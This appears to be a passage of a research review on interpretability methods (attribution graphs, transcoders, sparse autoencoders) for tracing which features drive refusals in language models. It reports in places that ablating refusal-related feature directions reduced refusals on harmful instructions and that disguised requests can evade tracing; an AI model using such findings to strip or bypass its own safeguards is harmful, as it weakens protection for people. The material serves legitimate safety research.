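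Cross-layer transcoders shorten the path for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". Per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version replaced with features in layer 1. The shorter path makes the graph easier to read and less likely to be broken by a missing step. It can also misrepresent the model. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another over several layers, and if the model really works that way, the cross-layer graph leaves out that interaction.

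### From the model to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues first replace the output of every MLP block with the dictionary's reconstruction and call the result the replacement model. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. To leave out easy tokens, the researchers tested only cases that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Agreement on ordinary text is therefore probably higher, but a model that agrees half the time is still a poor basis for explaining any particular refusal.

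Researchers correct the replacement model for each prompt they study, and call the result the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the true MLP output and its reconstruction at every token and layer, and add that difference back as a constant. Each difference appears in the graph as an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If an error node on "bomb" feeds a refusal feature, we can see how much it contributes but can't trace the path back any further.

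The remaining nonlinearities are in attention and normalisation. Attention weights depend on the vectors at both tokens, and before each block reads the stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size. The researchers freeze the attention weights and these divisors at their values on the prompt, which makes everything between one feature and the next linear. The graph can show what attention carried from "bomb" to the template tokens, but not why the heads attended to "bomb".

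With these corrections, the local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and output on that prompt. The error nodes supply whatever the dictionary misses, so the match would be exact even with a bad dictionary and is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

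The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes, and the likely next tokens. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the source's activation times a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} \big(v_s^{(l)}\big)^{\!\top} J^{(l \to l_t)}\, e_t.$$

Here $l_s$ and $l_t$ are the layers at which the two features read the stream, $v_s^{(l)}$ is the decoder vector that $s$ uses for layer $l$, and $J^{(l \to l_t)}$ covers every route from layer $l$ to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. In practice, one backward pass from each target gives the edges from all earlier nodes. The pass uses stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Routes through other features appear in the graph as paths of several edges.

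A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a refusal feature on some prompt receives +3.0 from a harm feature, +0.5 from the chat template, −1.5 from a fiction feature, and +0.4 from an error node, for a total input of 2.4. If we removed the harm feature and held the rest fixed, the input would fall to −0.6 and the refusal feature would switch off. If we removed only the fiction feature, the input would rise to 3.9.

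In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call such edge values exact if attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed. This exactness applies to the refusal feature's input, not to the effect of an ablation, which can lower the feature's activation by at most 2.4 because the activation can't go below zero.

### Pruning and influence over several steps

With around a hundred active features per token, a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total for the target, so that the inputs of each node sum to 1:

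$$S_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u \to t}|}.$$

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $S$ holds the one-step influences, $S^2$ the two-step influences, and so on, and their sum is

$$B = S + S^2 + S^3 + \cdots = (I - S)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A node's score is its total influence on the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

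In the refusal example, the absolute sizes of the inputs to the refusal feature add up to 5.4, so the harm feature supplies 3.0/5.4, or about 0.56, of the total. If the refusal feature supplies half of the input to the output, the harm feature's influence along this two-step path is 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28.

| Source | Edge to the refusal feature | Share of its input | Two-step influence on the output |
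|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feature | +3.0 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Fiction feature | −1.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Chat template | +0.5 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Error node | +0.4 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The fiction feature has the second-largest share, 0.14, although it works against the refusal. A reader who saw only the last two columns could mistake it for a cause of the refusal, half as important as the harm feature. To see that it works against the refusal, we have to multiply the signs of the edges along its path. The shares also hide cancellation, because both paths add to a feature's share even when one promotes refusal and the other suppresses it.

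The pseudocode in the appendix on pruning uses absolute values, as above. The main text also allows setting negative edges to zero before normalising, which raises the harm feature's share to 3.0/3.9, or 0.77, and reduces the fiction feature's share through this path to zero. Zeroing is probably the worse choice for a study of refusal, because a feature that acts only by suppression could drop out of the graph.

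By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. They measure the loss by completeness, the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from tokens and features in the graph rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70. Raising the threshold to 95 percent left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87.

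The replacement score is a stricter measure that counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt's tokens to the output. On a prompt in the style of a patent document, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness before pruning (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Error nodes can enter at more places in a long chain, so graphs that explain most single steps about equally well can differ a great deal in how much of the whole path they explain.

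### Grouping features and testing the paths

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts of the word, but only its first letter matters here. The researchers therefore combine them into a supernode, a group of features treated as a unit. In the diagram, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activates features for saying its first letter, and these activate features for saying "DAG". The researchers group features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed, and their choices are partly subjective.

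A graph describes the local replacement model, so it gives only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers change a group of features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph. They hold the MLP outputs fixed within a chosen range of layers, except for the change itself. They then let the later layers recompute, with attention still frozen. In the acronym example, inhibiting the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. The features for saying "DA" depended on both "Digital" and "Analytics".

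Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 provided a sharper test. The graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the approximate size. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but the same reasoning would predict 92. These results support the two paths fairly well, but the account of how the model combines them is incomplete.

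Some of these confirmations are nearly automatic. The test uses the same decoder vectors, encoder vectors and frozen attention as the graph, so a change in one feature is almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on the next. Effects further along the path are more informative. If a graph links a harm feature to a refusal feature and then to the word "I", inhibiting the harm feature will almost certainly lower the refusal feature's input, but it may not make "I" less likely. Ameisen and colleagues also usually changed whole groups of features, chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and often had to push features well past zero. Their case studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

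For a broader check, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Graph influence is thus a fairly good guide to which features affect which, at least over short distances, since the agreement between the two models weakens over many layers. But influence has no sign, so the researchers compared only absolute sizes, and the correlation is no evidence that the graphs correctly distinguish promotion from suppression.

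Hanna and Ameisen tested a path of several steps in Qwen 3 models. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". The graph for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, contains features for accountants that feed into features for saying "an". Ablating the features for the planned word lowered the probability of "an" where the models had been right, and strengthening them raised it where the models had been wrong. Strengthening random features did not help. When they strengthened the planned-word features while freezing all the others, so that only direct effects could reach the output, the effect was much weaker. Much of the influence therefore passes through intermediate features, as the graph indicates. The interventions had little effect when the right word was "a", which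 the models tend to choose anyway.

### Connections that hold across prompts

Each graph covers a single prompt. In a joint post of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations describe such graphs as execution traces rather than general algorithms. A graph for the bomb request can show which harm features contributed to that refusal, but not which ones can contribute to refusals in general.

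The dictionary's weights offer a partial answer. The part of an edge that runs through the residual stream alone has a weight that is the same on every prompt,

$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} v_s^{(l)},$$

which researchers call a virtual weight. The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share one stream, so almost any two of them have a nonzero weight, including pairs that never fire together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming games, many were with unrelated concepts. Weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features fire together,

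$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_t f_s]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\;V_{st},$$

made the list much easier to interpret. The correction works badly for suppression, however. If a fiction feature always silences a refusal feature, the two never fire together, the product $f_t f_s$ is always zero, and the adjusted weight is zero as well. The strongest suppressors are thus the ones that this method is most likely to miss. Virtual weights also leave out the routes through attention, on which the link between "bomb" and the template tokens depends.

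### Open tools

Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outside researchers apply the method to open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, an open library that computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs and lets users intervene on the features. Users supply only a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95 percent of the probability. Users can also trace the difference between two tokens. For refusal, these could be "I" and "Here".

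Hanna and colleagues repeated a result from Haiku on Gemma 2 2B. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas before answering "Austin". The researchers weakened these features and strengthened features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer then changed from "Austin" (44 percent) to "Sacramento" (30 percent).

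At publication the library handled models of up to 14 billion parameters. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page (PyPI is the public index of Python packages) lists more for version 0.5.0:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Transcoders available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
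| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer, for base and chat versions |

The dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 are especially useful for studying refusal, since base models aren't trained to refuse. The largest models in the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 lists have only per-layer transcoders. In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave worse graphs than cross-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic.

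Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lets people run the library in a browser. People had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by August 2025, according to Lindsey and colleagues. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the site could now trace circuits in Gemma 3. They also announced that the library works with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers collection if the user writes a short mapping of the model's parts. The user also needs transcoders for that model.

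Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open library for this training, *CLT-Forge*, which passes the trained transcoder to circuit-tracer to build the graphs. They trained 65,536 features for each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, and report replacement scores of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 across this model and GPT-2.

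Those scores may not hold for refusals. Draye and colleagues trained the Llama dictionary on ordinary web text, while Ameisen and colleagues included data from Haiku's later training. Without chat examples, a dictionary has little chance to learn features for the template tokens that the first word of a refusal depends on.

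## What goes wrong when a causal path is traced through a dictionary?

Some gaps in a dictionary are easy to see because they appear in an attribution graph as error nodes. Other faults are harder to notice because the graph can look complete while the model works differently. Either kind of fault could undermine a claim such as "the harm feature on 'bomb' activates the refusal feature on the last template token". Researchers have a test or a partial remedy for most of these faults.

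### Causes hidden in the reconstruction error

A path traced back from a refusal feature ends at an error node if the cause of the refusal lies in the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. This happened when Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace the refusal features back to anything in the request. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. But an explanation of the refusal would be most useful when a request is disguised.

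An error term can also sit in the middle of a path. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B, examined the circuit for verb agreement in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". As in Pythia-70M, removing the residual stream's error terms destroyed the circuit's performance. Performance recovered completely when the researchers restored a small group of features in the middle-to-late layers. The information had evidently passed through the error terms on its way to features in the dictionary. The researchers suspect that the error terms hold intermediate versions of features that the model builds over several layers, but they did not manage to test this.

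A larger dictionary may not capture what a smaller one misses. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that larger SAEs mostly have trouble reconstructing the same contexts as smaller ones. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of its length. The part of the error it could not predict seems to contain fewer unlearned features than the rest, but it accounts for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

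Some error will probably remain, so researchers need to measure how much it matters for a given path. They can report the share of a refusal feature's input that comes from error nodes, and they can remove those nodes to see whether the refusal feature switches off. If it does, the named features in the graph were not enough to activate it.

### Causes split among several features

Dictionaries often divide a concept more finely than a researcher would like, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that each feature for saying "during" was active on only some of them. These features became less general as the dictionary grew.

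Splitting a feature can make a strong cause look weak. In the earlier example, a refusal feature had a total input of 2.4, which included +3.0 from a harm feature and −1.5 from a fiction feature. Suppose a larger dictionary splits the harm feature into three, each of which adds 1.0. Ablating any one of them leaves the refusal feature with an input of 1.4, so it stays active and none of the three seems necessary on its own. Each of their edges is also smaller in absolute size than the fiction feature's edge, so pruning could remove all three and keep the fiction feature.

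A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for weapons and another for bombs. If the bomb feature's decoder vector also includes the weapons direction, that feature can represent the word "bomb" alone, which incurs a lower sparsity penalty than activating both. Training therefore favours a weapons feature that fires on rifles and grenades but not on bombs. Ablating the weapons feature on the bomb request would change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat the request as one about weapons.

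Switching from SAEs to transcoders does not solve absorption. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found transcoder features easier to interpret than SAE features, but absorption was equally common in both.

The features an SAE learns also depend on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, varied more across seeds than SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation. Features that appear in only one dictionary may still describe something real, because the same activations can be divided in several ways. But a claim that rests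 on one particular feature may not hold if the SAE is retrained with a different seed.

Smaller dictionaries split concepts less, but they leave more of the model's computation unexplained. Some researchers have tried nested dictionaries, called Matryoshka SAEs, in which general and specific features can coexist. Others train a second SAE on the features of the first to find what related features have in common. For most attribution graphs, though, researchers group related features into supernodes by hand.

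Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automated the grouping. For each graph, a language model writes a few probe prompts that resemble the original but vary its concepts. Fixed rules then group features by the words they fire on across these prompts. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the procedure sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, with a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotator had put 21 features into five groups, which scored 0.30. The larger number of features must account for part of the difference.

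For refusal, the natural test would be to ablate a group of harm features together, including specific ones such as the bomb feature. This avoids the false negatives caused by splitting and reduces those caused by absorption. But it is less precise, because a large effect doesn't show which features in the group produced it.

### Dictionaries trained on the wrong text

Sparse autoencoders have a limited number of features, and training assigns them to whatever is common in the data. Harmful text is fairly common on the web, but harmful requests to chatbots are much rarer. A dictionary trained on web text may therefore learn features for harm and miss those for refusal.

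Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested this on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open model, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained one SAE on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs were trained on activations from the same middle layer, and each had 32,768 features and used 400 million tokens. The researchers put the Pile text into the model's chat format, so template tokens cannot explain the difference between the two SAEs.

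They used the refusal direction as a known target. They passed the activations for harmful and harmless instructions through each SAE, computed the difference in means from the reconstructions, and compared it with the true direction. The SAE trained on chat data came considerably closer than the one trained on the Pile. When they tried to rebuild the direction from as few features as possible, they needed more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

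Standard quality measures gave little indication of such a large gap. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81 percent of the variance with 57 active features per token, and the Pile SAE explained 75 percent with 75 features. So a dictionary can reconstruct most of an activation and still represent refusal badly.

The features also differed. The two chat SAE features that contributed most to the refusal direction fired on template tokens at the end of harmful requests. The top two in the Pile SAE fired mostly at the end of the assistant's replies and on line breaks in text about chemistry. The Pile feature most similar to the refusal direction often fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it was closer to a harm feature than a refusal feature. The researchers took the most similar feature from each SAE and ablated its direction in the model on 100 harmful instructions. Ablating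 the chat feature's direction reduced refusals more than ablating the Pile feature's, and slightly more than ablating the refusal direction itself. They checked only informally that the model still gave sensible answers.

A graph built from a web-text dictionary might therefore show the harm features on "bomb" clearly but represent refusal on the template tokens only vaguely. The missing part of the path would then go into error nodes or features with unrelated labels.

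The text used to train an SAE seems to matter more than whether the SAE is trained on the base model or the chat model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. This is encouraging for studies that use base-model SAEs on chat models, including most of the SAEs in Gemma Scope. But good transfer between models does not make up for missing chat data, and a check of overall reconstruction could overlook the problem, as it nearly did here. Kissane and colleagues also used only one small model and trained a single SAE on each dataset, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

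The remedy can require fairly little data. An SAE trained only on the instructions from the chat data, about 100 million tokens, still reconstructed the direction better than the Pile SAE. A feature can also track a concept in one setting but not in another, and more training text may not solve that problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested Gemma 2 features for whether a question is answerable, a judgment related to one kind of refusal, and found that they performed inconsistently on new kinds of questions. A refusal feature identified on one set of harmful prompts therefore needs to be tested on others.

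### The right output by another route

An MLP block's output can usually be computed in more than one way, so a transcoder can match the output without using the block's mechanism. Researchers call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, where conclusions apply to another species only if the two are alike in the relevant respects.

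Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case where it doesn't. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, which requires two simple units per number:

$$y_i = \max(0, x_i) + \max(0, -x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on varied data found the original model's units. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up 5 percent of the training examples. The transcoder developed a feature for that specific input. The original mechanism needs three active units to process it, while the new feature can produce the right answer alone, so the sparsity penalty favours memorisation. The original model has no unit for this specific input and processes it like any other.

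The same could happen with refusal if a transcoder's training data contain many copies of the same request for a bomb. The transcoder might learn a feature that goes directly from that request to the refusal, even if the model first classifies the request as harmful. The graph would then show the correct output but omit the classification that led to it.

Olah's proposed remedy compares Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original model, changing the first number affects only the first output. The memorised feature responds to all three numbers together, so changing the first also affects the second and third outputs. Adding the penalty

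$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

to the training objective removed the memorised feature, though some of the others remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the note as preliminary and doesn't recommend an exact match in real models, because superposition should add small effects to the Jacobian that a transcoder has no reason to copy.

Cross-layer transcoders have a further weakness. Each feature can write to every later layer, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this lets the transcoder replace a multi-step calculation with a direct jump from input to output. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty. The penalty uses the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector, so a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers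 has a joined length of √9 = 3. Nine separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 9. Training therefore favours early features that predict the results of later layers over later features that reproduce the intermediate steps.

The researchers tested the argument on a two-layer model that they built by hand, so they knew its mechanism. It has four inputs, $a$ to $d$, each either true or false, and computes

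$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer works out whether each pair differs, and the second checks whether both do. A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer served as a lookup table for the final answer. In the original model, the answer disappears if the second-layer neuron is removed, so the second step is real. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data did recover it.

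The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer features' contribution to the most likely next token came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up fairly evenly across the layers.

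Gemma 2 2B can complete a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell", and the per-layer and cross-layer graphs explain this differently. The per-layer graph includes late features that promote present-tense verbs. These features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them changed "sell" to "selling" in the real licence and shifted the predictions in an invented licence to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, where the answer seemed to come almost directly from the words of the licence. The per-layer graph therefore suggests general grammar with some memorisation, while the cross-layer graph suggests memorisation alone.

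The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the true mechanism in Gemma, and that the intermediate step might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. One reader objected that the licence example may show only that this dictionary lacked a feature. Another wanted to see inputs on which the toy replacement gives wrong answers, since an unfaithful mechanism matters most if it leads to wrong predictions. The steering result is fairly good evidence that the verb features affect Gemma's output, but the claim that the training objective caused their absence has weaker support.

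If the argument is right, a cross-layer graph could show a direct edge from "bomb" to a refusal feature when the model's path actually runs through a harm feature. The harm feature would then seem to play no part. The higher replacement scores of cross-layer transcoders don't rule out this error, because shorter paths tend to raise the score whether or not the model computes the missing steps.

The proposed remedies include a separate penalty for each decoder vector and a limit on how many layers a feature can write to. The researchers had not tested either. A reader who tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. For now, a researcher can compare the two types of transcoder on the same prompt, then block information from passing between the relevant layers. The behaviour should persist if later layers only strengthen the same feature,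 and disappear if they need an intermediate result from an earlier layer.

A more general check is to replace only part of the model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original's next token 98.7 percent of the time, and takes this to rule out poor decomposition as the reason for a missing circuit. Such high agreement makes a large reconstruction failure unlikely, but the replacement could still reach the same outputs by a different mechanism. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used a stricter test on transcoders trained to imitate a reasoning model, replacing only the first few layers of the original, the last few or a single one. When the imitation was trained without a term called the bridging loss, its internal activations still resembled the original's, but the outputs of these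 mixed models diverged much more. Similar activations therefore didn't guarantee that the two models' layers could work together.

### Large changes and a linear graph

An attribution graph treats attention patterns and normalisation as fixed, so its edges are reliable only for changes that leave both nearly the same. Normalisation alone can produce effects that the graph doesn't predict. Suppose the residual stream at some token has length 10, and steering adds another vector of length 10 at a right angle to it. The new length is √200, or about 14.1. When the next block divides by this length instead of 10, everything already in the stream shrinks to 71 percent of its former size. A refusal feature with an input of 2.4 now receives 1.7, and if its threshold is 2, it switches off. The experiment would seem to show that the steered feature suppresses the refusal feature, even if the graph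 had no edge between them.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how quickly predictions deteriorate by making the same change in the local replacement model and the original, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew substantially over further layers, and the sizes of the effects became much less reliable than their directions. Larger dictionaries were worse at predicting size and slightly worse at predicting direction. The researchers suspect that fixed normalisation causes the errors in size. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction.

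This is a problem for refusal because the harm features on the request and the words of the reply may be many layers apart. A graph can accurately predict what a harm feature does in the next layer or two but still be inaccurate about how much it changes the reply.

Researchers tend to use strong interventions, which often adds to the problem. Ameisen and colleagues often had to activate a missing feature well above its usual level to change the output, probably because their interventions captured only part of the mechanism. Adding a cross-layer feature's decoder vectors at every layer can also count the same effect twice, because what the feature writes to one layer may already have caused part of what it writes to the next. Birardi and Paulo found that the output typically changes abruptly once steering passes a certain strength, while a linear graph predicts a proportional change.

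Ablation is usually a safer starting point than steering because it only removes something that was there, although zero can be an unusual value for a feature that is nearly always active. When steering is necessary, testing several strengths within the feature's normal range is more informative than testing one extreme value. An effect that appears only far outside that range is evidence that the model can respond this way, but weak evidence that it does so on ordinary requests.

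### Explanations that do not predict effects

A label based on the texts that activate a feature is weak evidence of how the feature affects later computation. A feature labelled "dangerous chemicals" might promote refusal, or help the model answer a question about laboratory safety.

Arithmetic is a good place to test labels, because researchers can check a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found that the labels they had based on example texts were often wrong. They had labelled one feature as sums that end in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 32 + 53. The researchers expect such mistakes to be more serious for refusal, where a dictionary may contain dozens of similar features and there is no complete table to check them against.

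A label based on one prompt can mislead. In the graph for the Dallas question, Birardi and Paulo found a feature that fired on the word "is" and looked like a detector for it. On their probe prompts, it also fired on "the" and "as", and most strongly just before the word "capital". It apparently made the model output "capital".

Birardi and Paulo cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that scores for automatic labels can be similar for trained models and for models with random weights. A good score therefore shows that a description fits a feature's activations, but not that the model has learned to use the feature.

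Yeo and colleagues separated harm features from refusal features without relying on written explanations. They grouped features by whether they mattered for every category of harm or only for some, then intervened on each group. Birardi and Paulo tested their own labels by swapping concepts. They suppressed the features for one state, its city and its capital, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. The best combination succeeded for 72.8 percent of 2,450 pairs. Random features, matched in number and layer, succeeded for 0.7 percent, and features with the same total influence in the graph but no shared label succeeded for 4.2 percent. In a task about painters, however, the labelled groups succeeded only 18.9 percent of the time, against 1.1 percent for random features. Labels can thus predict effects much better in one area than in another,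 so results for facts about states don't establish that labels such as "harmful request" are reliable.

### A protocol for a credible link

Together, these problems suggest a procedure for testing whether a harm feature drives a refusal feature.

1. **Make a prediction from the graph.** Before intervening, the researcher writes down which features should change, in which direction and by roughly how much. The prediction should extend at least one step beyond the direct edge, which an intervention with frozen attention confirms almost automatically.

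2. **Intervene on the upstream feature in the original model.** Ablation comes first, on the tokens where the harm feature fires. If the dictionary has split the concept, the researcher ablates the whole group as well as its members. Attention and normalisation should be free to respond in at least one version of the experiment. Birardi and Paulo left attention unfrozen for this reason.

3. **Measure the change downstream.** The main measure is the refusal feature's activation, followed by whether the complete reply is a refusal, since the first word is only a proxy. Results should be available for each prompt. In the study of SAE errors, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.53 on sentences where the model was confident. It worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest, so the average described hardly any of them. If nothing changes,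 a backup feature may have taken over, and the link is unconfirmed rather than disproved.

4. **Compare with matched controls.** Most features in a dictionary are inactive on any given prompt, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. A random control chosen from the whole dictionary is therefore too easy to beat. The control features should be active on the same tokens, come from the same layers and be equal in number. Removing them should also change the residual stream by a similar amount, which for one feature is $f_i\,\|v_i\|$. A second control set, matched for influence in the graph, tests whether harm features matter more than other features that the graph ranks as highly. The model should also still answer harmless requests normally, because a damaged model may stop refusing for reasons unrelated to harm.

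5. **Repeat with another dictionary.** A different random seed tests whether the result depends on one way of dividing up the activations. Switching between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders tests for skipped steps, and a dictionary trained on chat data tests for missing refusal features. Individual features will often have no exact match, so the comparison should be between groups that fire on the same content. If ablating the harm group lowers the refusal features' activation in both dictionaries, and clearly more than the controls do, the link is unlikely to be an artefact of either one.

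## How are the features that drive refusal identified?

To trace a refusal back to its causes, researchers first have to choose an endpoint. They can use the word "I" that opens the reply, but many features make that word likely for reasons unrelated to refusal. If they can find a refusal feature, or a small group of them, they have a more specific endpoint.

Features close to the refusal can play at least three roles. A deciding feature determines whether the model refuses, so changing it within its normal range changes the outcome. A mediating feature passes on some of the influence of earlier features, such as those for harm, although other features may do the same. An opening feature makes the refusal's first words more likely. One feature could play all three roles, but a trace that starts from a feature that only affects the opening words may explain only why the model said "I'm sorry",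 not why it declined.

Researchers have used four criteria to find refusal features: strong activation during a refusal, a decoder vector close to the refusal direction, attribution to the first word of the reply, and a change in behaviour under intervention. The first three suggest candidates, but only an intervention tests whether a feature drives refusal.

### Features that fire during a refusal

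The simplest method uses only one refusal. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. This left fewer than 100 candidates. When they amplified candidates one at a time, some made the model refuse more often and others did not. One feature active during the refusal made the model talk about Western philosophy regardless of the question.

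A feature can also fire because the refusal has already begun. The model produces the first token of its reply before it processes any of the reply's tokens, so a feature's activity on those tokens can't have caused the first one. That activity could still help to keep the refusal going.

Joad and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the features at the token just before the reply. They score each feature $j$ by how much more often it fires on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless prompts that it answered:

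$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{harmful, refused}) - f_j(\text{harmless, answered}).$$

A feature that fires on 90 percent of the refused prompts and 15 percent of the answered ones scores 0.75. The subtraction removes features for chat formatting or step-by-step instructions, which fire on both kinds of prompt. It can't separate harm from refusal, however, because the two sets of prompts differ in both. A weapons feature would score well if it also fired at that token. Comparing harmless prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers would be more informative.

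A feature that fires on nearly every refusal may still do little to cause refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied small models' responses to questions they could not answer, which were either refusals or confident errors. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-1.7B, an apology feature fired on 97 percent of refusals, but pushing the model's activations along that feature's direction never made the model open with an apology.

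### Features close to the refusal direction

Researchers can also compare every decoder vector with the refusal direction and keep the closest matches. This links the candidates to something known to control refusal. But Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the direction may also represent harm. When Yeo and colleagues separated harm features from refusal features by other means, the refusal features had a cosine similarity of 0.23 with the direction and the harm features 0.19, so similarity alone would hardly distinguish them.

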